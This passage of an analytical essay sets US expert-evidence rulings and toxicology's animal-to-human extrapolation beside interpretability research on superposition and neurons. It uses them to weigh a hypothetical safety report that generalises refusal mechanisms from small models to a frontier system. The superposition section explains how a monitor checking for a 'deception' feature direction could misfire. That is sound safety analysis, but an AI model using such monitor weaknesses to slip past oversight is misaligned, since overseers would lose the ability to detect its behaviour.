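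The court upheld the exclusion of the other two experts. The geneticist Robert Cabrera had described a mechanism in which exposure to acetaminophen sets off a series of biological events that ends in autism or ADHD. Cote found a gap at the start, between the drug and the first event, and another at the end, between the last event and a diagnosis. On appeal, the families defended only the start. The judges did not review this testimony because the second gap would have remained even if the families were right about the first.

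Cabrera had also declared all but one of the Bradford Hill criteria satisfied without explaining how much weight he gave to each. The judges pointed out that jurors who rejected one of his findings could not tell whether his conclusion still held. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't fit easily with their treatment of Baccarelli. They acknowledged some evidence that scientists do not regard such weighing as mandatory, and the practice of scientists had been decisive for Baccarelli. They upheld Cabrera's exclusion because trial judges have discretion over such rulings and earlier cases supported this one.

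Stan Louie, a professor of clinical pharmacy, testified that taking acetaminophen for at least 28 days in pregnancy doubles the risk of both conditions. He cited three studies, but two covered only ADHD, and the third measured development rather than diagnoses. The third study compared women who took no acetaminophen with a group who took it for anything from about 28 days to the whole pregnancy. The doubling was an average for that group. Suppose half the group took the drug for a month and had no extra risk, while the other half took it for much longer and had three times the usual risk. The average risk would still be double, but 28 days of use would have harmed nobody. The Second Circuit quoted Joiner and held that Cote was entitled to find the "analytical gap" too great.

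### Solvents in Orlando

The second decision, *Davis v. Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2026), came fifteen days later from the Eleventh Circuit, which the Supreme Court had reversed in *Joiner* for reviewing a judge's exclusion of experts too strictly. This time the Eleventh Circuit upheld an exclusion. Workers and residents blamed solvents from a Lockheed plant in Orlando for multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease and other illnesses. Their main expert, Daniel Kantor, said he had used the "weight of the evidence" method, as Joiner's experts had.

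The judges accepted that the method can be reliable. But Kantor disclosed only some of the search terms he had used to find studies, and gave examples of "some of the factors" he had used to judge them. He named the studies that supported him without saying how he had sorted them or compared rival explanations. After Lockheed's experts complained that he had ignored the Bradford Hill criteria, he addressed them in one sentence, for one study. The Eleventh Circuit held that an expert who uses this method must explain how he weighed the evidence, because a method this flexible can easily be used to choose studies to fit a conclusion.

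A second expert, Ronald Kendall, had largely adopted the reports of Kantor and a statistician. Adopting another expert's conclusion adds no evidence for it. The statistician had found higher death rates in a postal area near the plant, but did not know how much solvent people in either that area or the comparison area had been exposed to. The court called Kendall's main opinion the kind of bald assertion that Joiner warns against.

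The two July decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Cabrera failed in New York for much the same reason as Kantor in Florida. The courts might disagree about an expert who gives full reasons that the trial judge finds weak. The Second Circuit would let the jury decide, provided that scientists in the field could reasonably disagree. The Eleventh Circuit did not have to decide that question, because Kantor had explained so little. In a separate opinion, Judge Luck stressed that plaintiffs in such cases must show what level of exposure is harmful to people. This could be difficult for the acetaminophen families, who have lost Louie, the expert who had tried to identify a harmful amount.

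### Royalties and wind

The two cases with the sharpest disagreement about requirement (b) have nothing to do with disease mechanisms.

The Federal Circuit's *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025) reviewed an award of about $20 million that EcoFactor, a small company, had won from Google over a smart thermostat patent. EcoFactor's expert, David Kennedy, testified that three other companies had agreed to pay a certain per-unit rate, redacted in the published opinion, and that Google should pay it too. The licences showed that each company had paid a lump sum. One stated that EcoFactor believed the sum reflected the per-unit rate, but added that the amount "is not based upon sales". Another stated that the company paying did not accept the rate as reasonable. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler's summary of the case, EcoFactor's chief executive supported Kennedy's account from his "general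 understanding", without having seen the companies' sales data.

The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ordered a new trial on damages. Kennedy's method of imagining a negotiation between the two sides was standard. But he gave an opinion about what the other companies had agreed to using data that showed only what EcoFactor wanted.

The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2025). Lee Ann Sommerville lived near a West Virginia plant that released ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer, and wanted its owners to pay for medical tests. Ranajit Sahu used a standard computer program to estimate how much gas had reached her and her neighbours. The trial judge did not object to the program but rejected the data Sahu put into it. Sahu had used wind measurements taken at the plant in 1985 and 1986 for the period from 1984 to 2019. He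 had also used 1984 emissions figures that Union Carbide had given to regulators with a warning that they were "drastically overstated".

The appeals judges reversed the exclusion, two to one. The majority pointed out that Sahu had explained his choices and that the trial judge had ignored his explanations or preferred those of the companies' expert. The trial judge had also made his own scientific claim, that winds at one place cannot blow from several directions at once, and the majority cited tornadoes as a counterexample. But the majority also relied on a broader principle from a 2017 decision, that questions about the "factual underpinnings" of an opinion affect its weight, not its admissibility.

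The wind data involve a kind of extrapolation, from two years to thirty-six. Sahu justified this by saying that no other measurements from the plant were available and that, in his professional experience, any variation would not be significant. The Fourth Circuit thought this was good enough for a jury to hear. Six days earlier, in Engilis, the Ninth Circuit had rejected a similar appeal to experience by Schneider. His position was worse, though, because he had ignored a large literature, while Sahu was making up for missing records.

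### Whether the amendment changed the law

In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the plant's owners, Union Carbide and Covestro, asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. They argued that the First and Fourth Circuits always leave challenges to an expert's factual basis to the jury, while five other circuits do so only after the judge has found that basis sufficient. As the losing side, they had good reason to make the conflict look stark. On 26 May 2026, the Court declined to hear the case, according to its docket for *Union Carbide Corporation, et al., Petitioners v. Lee Ann Sommerville* (2026), but this does not mean that the justices agreed with the Fourth Circuit.

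One view is that the amendment changed nothing of substance. The committee wrote that the amendment was "simply intended to clarify" that the existing standard of proof applies to experts. The Federal Circuit agrees, and the Ninth Circuit noted that Engilis would have lost under either version of the rule. On this view, the proponent has had the same burden all along, and judges who left the sufficiency of an expert's data to the jury were already making a mistake before 2023.

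The other view is that the law changed in practice wherever judges had been making that mistake. The trial judge in the Roundup litigation once said that the Ninth Circuit seemed "more tolerant of shaky expert opinions than other circuits", according to *Clearing the Weeds*, a commentary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Several of the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions had told judges to apply Rule 702 with a "liberal thrust" in favour of admission. In Engilis, the court confirmed that there is no presumption in favour of admission. Lawyers who defend companies want other courts to do the same. Rybicki, Salek and Levin (2025) argue in *A Step Backward for Rule 702* that the Fourth Circuit contradicted "the letter and purpose" of the amendment by returning to an outdated formula.

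The Second Circuit tried to find a middle position between the two camps in a footnote in Rutledge. It told judges to take a hard look at whether an opinion is reliable without deciding whether it is persuasive, and conceded that this is "easier said than done".

The first view seems right about the text, at least on the burden, which Daubert had already placed on the proponent. The second seems right about the courts, since the committee would probably not have spent six years restating a standard that every judge was applying. Neither view supports the Fourth Circuit's broad principle. Requirement (b) has made sufficient facts a condition of admissibility since 2000, so judges cannot always leave challenges to an expert's facts to the jury. The outcome in Sommerville is easier to defend, because Sahu gave reasons that the trial judge did not properly consider.

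### Applying the two readings to AI models

The dispute matters to the analogy with AI because it affects how courts treat a claim that rests on a respectable study but has no evidence connecting the study to the claim.

If the amendment only clarified the law, older decisions keep their authority unless they plainly conflict with the rule, and some of them admit expert testimony readily. A researcher could cite them to argue that a claim about the frontier model should be heard if it rests on a sound experiment on the small model and a sensible reason for using that model. The reason might be that outsiders cannot inspect the frontier system and that developers trained both models to refuse dangerous requests. Doubts about how similar the models are would then only reduce the claim's weight. The Fourth Circuit treated Sahu's wind data in much the same way. But a lack of better data explains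 only why someone used the data they had, and doesn't show that wind in 1986 resembles wind in 2019 or that two models refuse in the same way.

If the amendment changed the law, the researcher could not rely on the generous decisions. The report would have to show that the small model's results are probably a sufficient basis for the statement about the frontier system. If nobody has compared the two models, the claim would fail, however plausible. By analogy with Engilis, the comparison would also have to be in the report when the developer publishes it. An engineer's later assurance, based on years of experience, that refusal mechanisms hardly vary would come too late and would not explain enough. Whether this is a sensible burden for safety decisions is a separate question.

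Rutledge complicates this by tying the standard to what researchers in a field normally do. Epidemiologists have argued about the Bradford Hill criteria since 1965, but interpretability researchers have no checklist of similar age for deciding when a result carries over to another model. If they usually limit their conclusions to the model they studied, a safety report that goes further departs from their practice. A report that follows their practice may still not meet the standard, even if they usually generalise freely. The Second Circuit warned that an opinion is not reliable merely because other scientists have published the same view.

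Suppose the developer improves the invented safety report by citing experiments on five open models of increasing size. In four of them, switching off a small group of components stopped most refusals, but in the fifth it did not. Under either reading, this is far better evidence than an experiment on one small model, but the court cases suggest the developer would still have to explain several things.

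It would have to mention the fifth model and give a reason for discounting it, which Kantor never did for the studies that didn't support him. Pearson's reasons are good examples. A similar reason here might be that the researchers tested the fifth model before its developer had trained it to refuse, much as the rat cells were too young, or that they switched off too few components to have any effect. Saying that "models vary" would not be such a reason.

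The report could not apply an average to every model. If switching off the components removed 80 per cent of refusals on average across the other four models, the figure might be 98 per cent in the smallest and 60 per cent in the largest. Because the frontier system is larger still, the trend would matter more than the average, and it would count against the claim. Louie made the same mistake when he applied a whole group's average to the women who had taken the drug for the shortest time.

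If switching off the components reduced refusals in some models and increased them in others, the results would establish only the weaker claim that the components affect refusal. The developer could not predict from these results what the components do in the frontier system.

As with Cabrera's mechanism, closing one gap would not close the next. Even with convincing evidence that the frontier system has the same components, the developer would need separate evidence for the monitoring plan.

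## Saccharin and aflatoxin: how toxicologists argue from animals to people

In 1977 Canadian researchers reported bladder tumours in male rats whose diet was 5 per cent saccharin, an artificial sweetener. To match that dose for body weight, a person would have to drink hundreds of cans of diet soda a day. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a ban, but Congress blocked it and required a warning label instead. In 1981 the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, listed saccharin as a suspected human carcinogen. The programme removed it from the list in 2000. By then toxicologists could explain how saccharin causes tumours in rats and why it probably doesn't in people, an explanation of a kind that Joiner's experts never gave for their mice.

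### The default rule and the problem of dose

Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin (2025) write in *Reference Guide on Toxicology*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for American judges, that a compound's effect in one mammal will usually occur in another. If mercury damages the kidneys of laboratory animals, for example, it very probably damages human kidneys at some dose. Exceptions arise where species differ in how they absorb, break down or excrete a compound.

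The rule does not specify that dose. When regulators began setting limits for food additives, they typically took the highest dose that did no observable harm to rodents and divided it by 100. They allowed a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than rodents, and another ten because some people are more sensitive than others. These factors are a precaution and are not based on data about the particular chemical.

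In *A Daubert Motion*, the toxicologist Melnick (2005) defends the rule against judges who dismiss animal evidence. He points out that every known human carcinogen that researchers have adequately tested in animals has caused cancer in them. Ignoring animal results can also be dangerous. Experiments showed that butadiene, an industrial gas, was a potent carcinogen in animals more than ten years before US regulators cut its workplace limit from 1,000 parts per million to 1. These are good reasons to be cautious about a chemical that gives rats cancer, but they don't establish that it gives people cancer. Even if all human carcinogens cause cancer in animals, some animal carcinogens may be harmless to people.

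Toxicologists also have a good reason for using doses that nobody would ordinarily encounter. Eaton and colleagues imagine a chemical that, at a realistic dose, causes a tumour in one animal in 100, while six in 100 develop the tumour anyway. A researcher who compares 100 exposed animals with 100 unexposed ones should expect seven tumours against six, a difference that could easily be chance. At ten times the dose, the expected result is sixteen against six, which is much less likely to be chance. Regulators often worry about risks as low as one in a million, and a researcher would need either 100,000 times the realistic dose or millions of animals to detect them.

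The drawback is that a very high dose can do damage in ways that a low one cannot. Acetaminophen, the painkiller in the Rutledge case, is safe for most people in normal amounts, but 10 to 15 grams in a day can use up a protective substance in the liver and cause serious injury. Someone who studied only overdoses would be badly misled about what two tablets do.

### Why saccharin harms rats

Saccharin passes through the body almost unchanged and does not damage DNA directly, so toxicologists looked for another way it could cause tumours. They found that large amounts of sodium saccharin change rats' urine so that a gritty deposit containing calcium phosphate forms in it. The deposit injures the cells lining the bladder, and the lining grows back. When this continues for most of a rat's life, the extra cell division creates many more chances for cancer to start.

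Rats, especially males, are unusually prone to this because their urine is concentrated and high in protein. Researchers tested the explanation in several ways. Other sodium salts, including a form of vitamin C, had similar effects on rats' bladders at high doses, which suggests that saccharin itself is not the cause. Making the urine more acidic prevented the damage. Mice that ate saccharin did not develop the bladder tumours.

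The explanation also implied that the deposit should not form in human urine, so saccharin should not harm people's bladders. Researchers gave saccharin to 20 monkeys for up to 24 years and found neither the deposit nor any bladder damage. The monkeys' dose was far below the rats', so this study alone could not rule out harm at extreme doses, but people do not consume that much saccharin. Studies of people, including diabetics who had used sweeteners heavily, found no consistent increase in bladder cancer.

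In 1997 a panel of outside scientists narrowly voted against removing saccharin from the list, but the programme removed it three years later. The case for removal is still much stronger than a general objection that rats are not people, because it identifies the step at which the two differ and gives evidence from both species. It also had to overcome a default assumption that the animal evidence applied to people, whereas in Joiner the experts relying on animal studies had to justify applying them to people.

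### Which rodent to believe about aflatoxin

Aflatoxins are poisons from moulds that grow on maize and peanuts. They cause liver cancer in rats, but adult mice are largely resistant. People who are exposed to more aflatoxin also have more liver cancer, but they may differ from other people in other ways that affect their risk, and researchers can't ethically feed aflatoxin to volunteers to find out. Rats and mice are equally distant relatives of humans, so overall resemblance doesn't show which animal is the better guide to the effect in people.

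The philosopher Daniel Steel uses this example in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which the cognitive scientist Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, reviews and quotes at length. Toxicologists compared what happens to aflatoxin in each species, stage by stage:

1. Enzymes in the liver turn aflatoxin into a reactive form. This happens in all three species, and fastest in mice.
2. Other enzymes neutralise the reactive form. Mice do this extremely well, while rats and people do not.
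3. What remains binds to DNA. The resulting compounds, called DNA adducts, form in the livers of living rats and in human cells.
4. Cells with adducts mutate unusually often. Researchers saw the same type of mutation in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory, and found it in activated cancer genes in exposed rats but not in unexposed ones.

Steel concludes that the rat is the better guide. Someone who had compared only the first stage would have thought mice the most vulnerable of the three.

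The comparison also suggests that the rat may underestimate the danger to people, because human cells formed considerably more adducts than rat cells. Trott reasonably objects that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living rats, so the difference could come from the dish. Testing rat cells in a dish as well would settle the question. Eaton and colleagues are also wary of laboratory cells, partly because it is hard to know what concentration in a dish corresponds to the dose reaching a living organ.

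Mice are not completely immune, either. Researchers have produced tumours by giving aflatoxin to infant mice, whose livers have little of the neutralising enzyme. This fits well with the explanation that the enzyme protects mice from aflatoxin.

Steel calls this way of arguing comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the model, then compares the model and the target at the steps where they are likely to differ and where a difference would change the conclusion. For carcinogens, metabolism is an obvious step to compare, because how the body processes a chemical often determines whether it is harmful.

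### The extrapolator's circle

Steel developed the method partly in answer to an argument that extrapolation can never do any useful work. He calls it the extrapolator's circle, and it runs as follows:

1. We need a model only when we cannot find out what we want by studying the target directly.
2. A result from the model holds for the target only if the two are alike in the respects that matter to the result.
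3. To know that they are alike in those respects, we must already know how the cause works in the target.
4. If we already know that, we don't need the model.

An extrapolation is therefore either unjustified or unnecessary. Critics of animal experiments have used versions of this argument, and it would apply equally to extrapolations from small language models.

The first premise is close to a definition of the problem. The second is weaker because it needs some way of telling which respects matter. Reiss (2017) counts a difference as important if it concerns a feature responsible for the causal relationship. Differences in digestion, for example, are important to whether a substance is poisonous. They are not important to whether printing money raises prices, but differences between countries' monetary systems are.

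One way to avoid the third premise is to assume that results carry over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Steel calls this simple induction and rejects it as a general policy. It makes extrapolation easiest when people know least about the model and the target, because they can then name few differences between the two. The toxicologists' default rule is better justified because it rests on long experience with many chemicals in many mammals.

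Steel replies that the third premise is false. We need to know something about the target, but much less than the whole process. The toxicologists compared a few stages of the process in human cells and relied on rats for the rest, without ever tracing aflatoxin from a peanut to a tumour in a human being.

A researcher can sometimes measure one late stage instead of several earlier ones. The number of DNA adducts, for example, depends on how much aflatoxin reaches the liver, how quickly the liver activates it and how well the liver neutralises it. If any difference in those earlier stages must change the number of adducts, the researcher can count adducts without measuring the earlier stages.

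The model and the target also do not have to match exactly. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper that also argues for comparative process tracing, says that any account of extrapolation must be able to handle differences that matter. The inference from rats to people about aflatoxin passes that test if people form more adducts than rats. That difference would make the rat a poor guide to how many people will fall ill, but it would strengthen the claim that aflatoxin can cause cancer in people.

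### Objections to Steel's reply

The method works only if researchers compare the right stages, and choosing them takes a good deal of prior knowledge. Toxicologists usually have that knowledge, but Eaton and colleagues acknowledge that even toxicologists do not know exactly which of the substances the body makes from benzene, a long-studied industrial chemical, poison the bone marrow. Mice are more sensitive to benzene than rats, and learning how the two species process it differently would give researchers a useful clue. Until they learn this, it is hard to say which stage to compare in people.

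Using a late stage as a shortcut has its own risks. Differences between species at earlier stages might cancel out at one dose but not at another. For example, a species that both activates and neutralises a chemical faster than another might form the same number of adducts until the dose overwhelms its neutralising enzymes. The chemical could also cause harm by a route that bypasses the chosen stage, so someone who checked saccharin only for DNA damage would have wrongly concluded that it was safe for rats.

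The problem of circularity also returns when the claim is about amounts. Finding the same few stages in human cells may be enough to conclude that aflatoxin can cause liver cancer in people. But to predict how many cases a given level of contamination will cause, a researcher would need to know how large each difference between the animals and people is and how those differences combine. Gathering that much information about people might be no easier than measuring their cancer rate directly.

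The target can also change. Steel cites the anthropologist James Scott's account of an irrigation scheme that let Malaysian villagers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Poorer villagers, who lived by working on other people's land, did well at first. But with two crops the landowners had to harvest quickly, so they began renting machines and hired fewer workers. An accurate study of the village before the scheme would not have predicted this, because the scheme changed the arrangements the study described.

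Trott concludes from the book that many, perhaps most, extrapolations in biology and the social sciences are premature. He also reads Steel more as describing how scientists extrapolate successfully than as giving them a procedure to follow. On that reading, the objections have limited force. A single success is enough to refute the claim that extrapolation is always unjustified or unnecessary. Aflatoxin looks like such a success, though it doesn't show that the next extrapolation will succeed.

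### Heartburn pills, processed meat and brake pads

In 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court had to decide how far experts can rely on studies of a chemical when the lawsuit concerns a product that contains it. The product was Zantac, a heartburn drug whose active ingredient, ranitidine, can break down into NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. Manufacturers withdrew the drug from the US market in 2019 and 2020. Nearly 75,000 people sued in Delaware, claiming it had given them cancer.

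The ranitidine scare began with tests that modeled the human stomach badly. Valisure, an online pharmacy, reported more than three million nanograms of NDMA per tablet, while the FDA's daily limit was 96 nanograms. But it had heated the tablets to 266 degrees Fahrenheit (130 Celsius). At body temperature it found none, except when it added a nearly lethal amount of salt to an artificial stomach. The FDA's tests found far less NDMA than Valisure had reported, although some pills exceeded the limit.

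The plaintiffs' experts relied heavily on studies of people who were exposed to NDMA in other ways, mainly by eating processed meat or breathing fumes in rubber factories. The trial judge let them testify. Justice LeGrow wrote the opinion reversing that decision in *In re Zantac* (2025). She explained that the experts could use studies of NDMA, but they had to link the exposures in those studies reliably to the exposure from the pills. It was not enough to argue that NDMA causes cancer, that ranitidine contains or turns into NDMA, and that ranitidine therefore causes cancer.

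In some ways this gap was narrower than the one between rats and people, because NDMA is the same molecule in a sausage and in a tablet, and the studies were of humans. But the experts had not accounted for the other carcinogens in processed meat and rubber fumes. None of them concluded that the NDMA levels in the studies were comparable to those in ranitidine, and one admitted that he had not tried to match the doses. Another had converted inhaled doses into swallowed ones, but he relied on a single study of British rubber workers. The trial judge had conceded that this "may be a bridge too far" and left it to the jury.

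LeGrow contrasted these experts with those in an earlier Delaware case about brake pads containing chrysotile, a form of asbestos. The earlier experts had relied on studies of unrefined chrysotile. They bridged the gap by comparing the size and shape of the fibres that people could breathe in, which are the main reasons asbestos causes cancer. The court accepted their evidence in 2009. Their approach is very close to Steel's method, though nobody called it that. They needed only to compare brake dust with raw chrysotile in the respect most likely to make a difference, not to explain fully how the dust causes disease.

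Researchers had already studied people who took ranitidine, which was a further problem for the Zantac experts. One expert had reviewed nine such studies of colorectal cancer. None found a statistically significant increase in risk, and two found a significant decrease. The first premise of the extrapolator's circle therefore hardly applied, since there was direct evidence about the target. The experts could still have had a good reason to prefer the NDMA studies, for instance that the ranitidine studies had not followed people for long enough, but according to LeGrow, no expert explained the preference.

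The plaintiffs then asked to add to their experts' reports, and the trial court refused. In April 2026, in another *In re Zantac* opinion, Judge Jones ruled for the manufacturers on every complaint filed by 1 December 2025. People who sued later may still offer better evidence. A federal judge in Florida had excluded similar experts in 2022, and the appeal was pending when Jones ruled.

### Partial access to the target

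All of the successful arguments here used some evidence from the target, in this case people. Toxicologists could not feed people aflatoxin, but they could study human cells in a dish, test human urine, examine breathable fibres from brake pads, and compare cancer rates among people who did and did not use sweeteners. Studying only rats, however carefully, would not have told them whether people neutralise aflatoxin as mice do.

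In the hypothetical safety report on refusals, the developer has this kind of access and outsiders mostly don't. The developer could make a useful comparison without mapping the whole frontier system. If the small model refuses when some components signal to others that a request is dangerous, the developer could look for that signal in the frontier system and test whether blocking it stops the refusals.

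An outsider who sees only the frontier system's answers can compare the last stage, the refusals themselves. A large difference in what the two models refuse would be a warning, but matching refusals would not show that the mechanisms match, since two networks can reach the same answer by different methods. Even the developer would have trouble knowing where to look. Toxicologists check metabolism because they have seen it matter for one chemical after another, and interpretability researchers have had far less time to learn where language models tend to differ.

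## Toy networks: from superposition and modular addition to language models

Toxicologists studied rats and mice to learn which stages of aflatoxin poisoning to compare in people. Interpretability researchers can use toy models in much the same way, by working out a toy model's mechanism completely and then looking for it in a language model. Two toy models have been especially influential. One stores more features than it has dimensions, and the other does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

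### Five features in two dimensions

A famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons with several unrelated triggers polysemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, investigated a possible cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. They trained very small networks to compress a list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then recover the original:

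x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the original list, with a 0 for each absent feature and a number up to 1 for each present one. The matrix W compresses the list, and Wᵀ, the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, expands it again. The network then adds b, a list of constants called biases, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The result, x′, is the network's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W and b to make the reconstruction more accurate, and errors on important features count for more.

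In one experiment, the networks had to fit five features into two dimensions. Each stored feature has its own direction, but two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. When all five features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

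Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart. If every direction has length 1, the overlap between neighbours is the cosine of 72 degrees, about 0.31. For corners further apart, it is the cosine of 144 degrees, about −0.81. With biases of zero, the network would reconstruct two simple inputs as follows:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 present, before ReLU | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
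| Only 1 present, after ReLU | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 present, before ReLU | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 present, after ReLU | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is present, the network outputs it correctly but also outputs 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, which are absent. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. A bias of −0.31 would remove it but also reduce feature 1 to 0.69. The network can compensate by changing the lengths of the directions, and the trained networks did something like this.

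The result is worse when features 1 and 3 occur together. The sum of their directions points exactly in the direction of feature 2, so the network's output for feature 2, which is absent, is about three times as large as its output for either feature that is present. Such errors add little to the network's overall error because they are uncommon. If each feature is present 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about four in five of the inputs that contain any feature contain only one.

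If feature 2 stood for deception, a safety monitor that checked for its direction would raise a false alarm whenever features 1 and 3 were active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues warn that comparing a model's activations with known examples of deceptive behaviour could mislead for this reason. They also point out that a full list of a network's features would bring us much closer to showing that it will never do certain things, but superposition makes the list hard to compile.

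"Toy Models of Superposition" also shows that networks can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. One network was trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 neurons, although the straightforward method takes two neurons per feature. When features were common, each neuron handled one. As features became rarer, more neurons handled several, and eventually all of them did.

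### From the toy model to larger ones

Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition itself to occur in real networks too, but thought the pentagons might be peculiar to the toy model. This is more cautious than the usual claim that language models also use superposition and that this is why their neurons are hard to interpret.

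"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) used a model whose features the researchers had chosen themselves, so they could check which ones it had stored. Nobody has a complete list of features for a language model. The paper's evidence linking the toy model to real networks was mainly a resemblance, since both contain a mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons. In the image-recognition network InceptionV1, the later layers had more polysemantic neurons, which fits the toy model if those layers deal with rarer features. But researchers had proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons in the first place, and any other cause of such neurons might produce the same resemblance.

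Sparse autoencoders later let researchers look for overlapping features in much larger models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active at once on average. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Turning features up or down changed the model's output in ways that fit the researchers' interpretations.

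These results show that the method works at least partly on a large model. They are weaker evidence of superposition, which Templeton and colleagues took as a starting hypothesis. The researchers chose the size of the dictionary, so 34 million is not a count of the model's features. About 65 per cent of the entries never became active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers also acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether the entries matched what the model computes.

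In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good scores show that an autoencoder has found real features. They made artificial activations by packing 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, yet accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. The researchers then trained autoencoders on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, while holding some of the autoencoders' parameters at or near random values. These restricted versions scored almost as well as normal ones on how interpretable their entries were (0.87 against 0.90), and about the same on a test of editing the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

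The second experiment is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it sounds, because one of the restricted versions could turn each direction up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves room for real learning. Neither experiment counts against superposition, which the researchers had built into the artificial data. But an autoencoder's scores cannot establish that its entries are the model's own features, so they are poor support for extending the toy model's findings to language models.

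### A prediction about scale

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found a way to test the toy model without a list of features. They modified the model to let them turn superposition up or down, and measured how its error, or loss, fell as they added dimensions. With weak superposition, how the loss fell depended on how common the different features were. With strong superposition, the loss was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions across a wide range of feature frequencies, so doubling the dimensions halved the loss.

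The toy model implies that loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions raised to the power 1. They tested this on four families of open models with between about 100 million and 70 billion weights. After setting aside the part of the loss that does not depend on size, they found that the rest fell in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions raised to the power 0.91, give or take 0.04.

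This is better evidence than a resemblance between neurons, because the measurement could easily have been 0.3. The evidence is still incomplete, because the toy model has no transformer layers, which also add to the loss in a language model. Liu and colleagues assume that the loss from the layers shrinks at a similar rate. They expect the layers to matter more in models above 70 billion weights, because developers seem to have enlarged those mainly by adding layers. Frontier systems are probably in that range.

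Liu and colleagues also measured overlap directly, in the matrix that a language model uses to choose its next token. This matrix has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so more than 50,000 directions may share a few thousand dimensions. They found that the models represented rare tokens, with overlapping directions, rather than ignoring them as the toy model ignored some features when features were common. The average squared overlap was roughly one divided by the number of dimensions, the same as for random directions. This is evidence of crowding, but not of neat arrangements like the pentagon.

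There is good evidence that open language models use superposition to represent tokens at their output. The evidence is weaker that a frontier system uses it to represent a concept like deception in its middle layers. Finding superposition in the output matrix also does not show that superposition makes neurons polysemantic, because that matrix contains no neurons.

### The dispute over neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata had retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary improvements to its architecture. In the last layer, 99 to 100 per cent of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories,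 such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

This undercuts one of the observations that Elhage and colleagues used to support the toy model. It also suggests another reason why a neuron may look polysemantic. One neuron that Cammarata describes first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron's final form might think it responded to unrelated things.

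The title refers to neural networks in general, but the main estimate for language models comes from "preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B", an open model with 32 billion weights. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately, and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these sides have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

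Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, and refers readers to a companion paper for more detail. But *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper, sets out to study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is about the size of the first model and comes from the same developer. A report of similar results is in any case weak support for extending the finding to larger systems, because the 90 per cent figure depends on several judgements. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a stricter auditor might call those separate jobs. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis. It is reasonable as a hypothesis, but a safety report could not cite it as a finding about a frontier system.

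Anthropic published a different kind of evidence in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

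The example in Anthropic's post comes from one of Meta's open models, so it is not a finding about Claude. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) also studies open models. In that paper, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Other researchers have asked how many neurons a model needs at a time. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a model's computations can be described with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of certain neurons at each token, the loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

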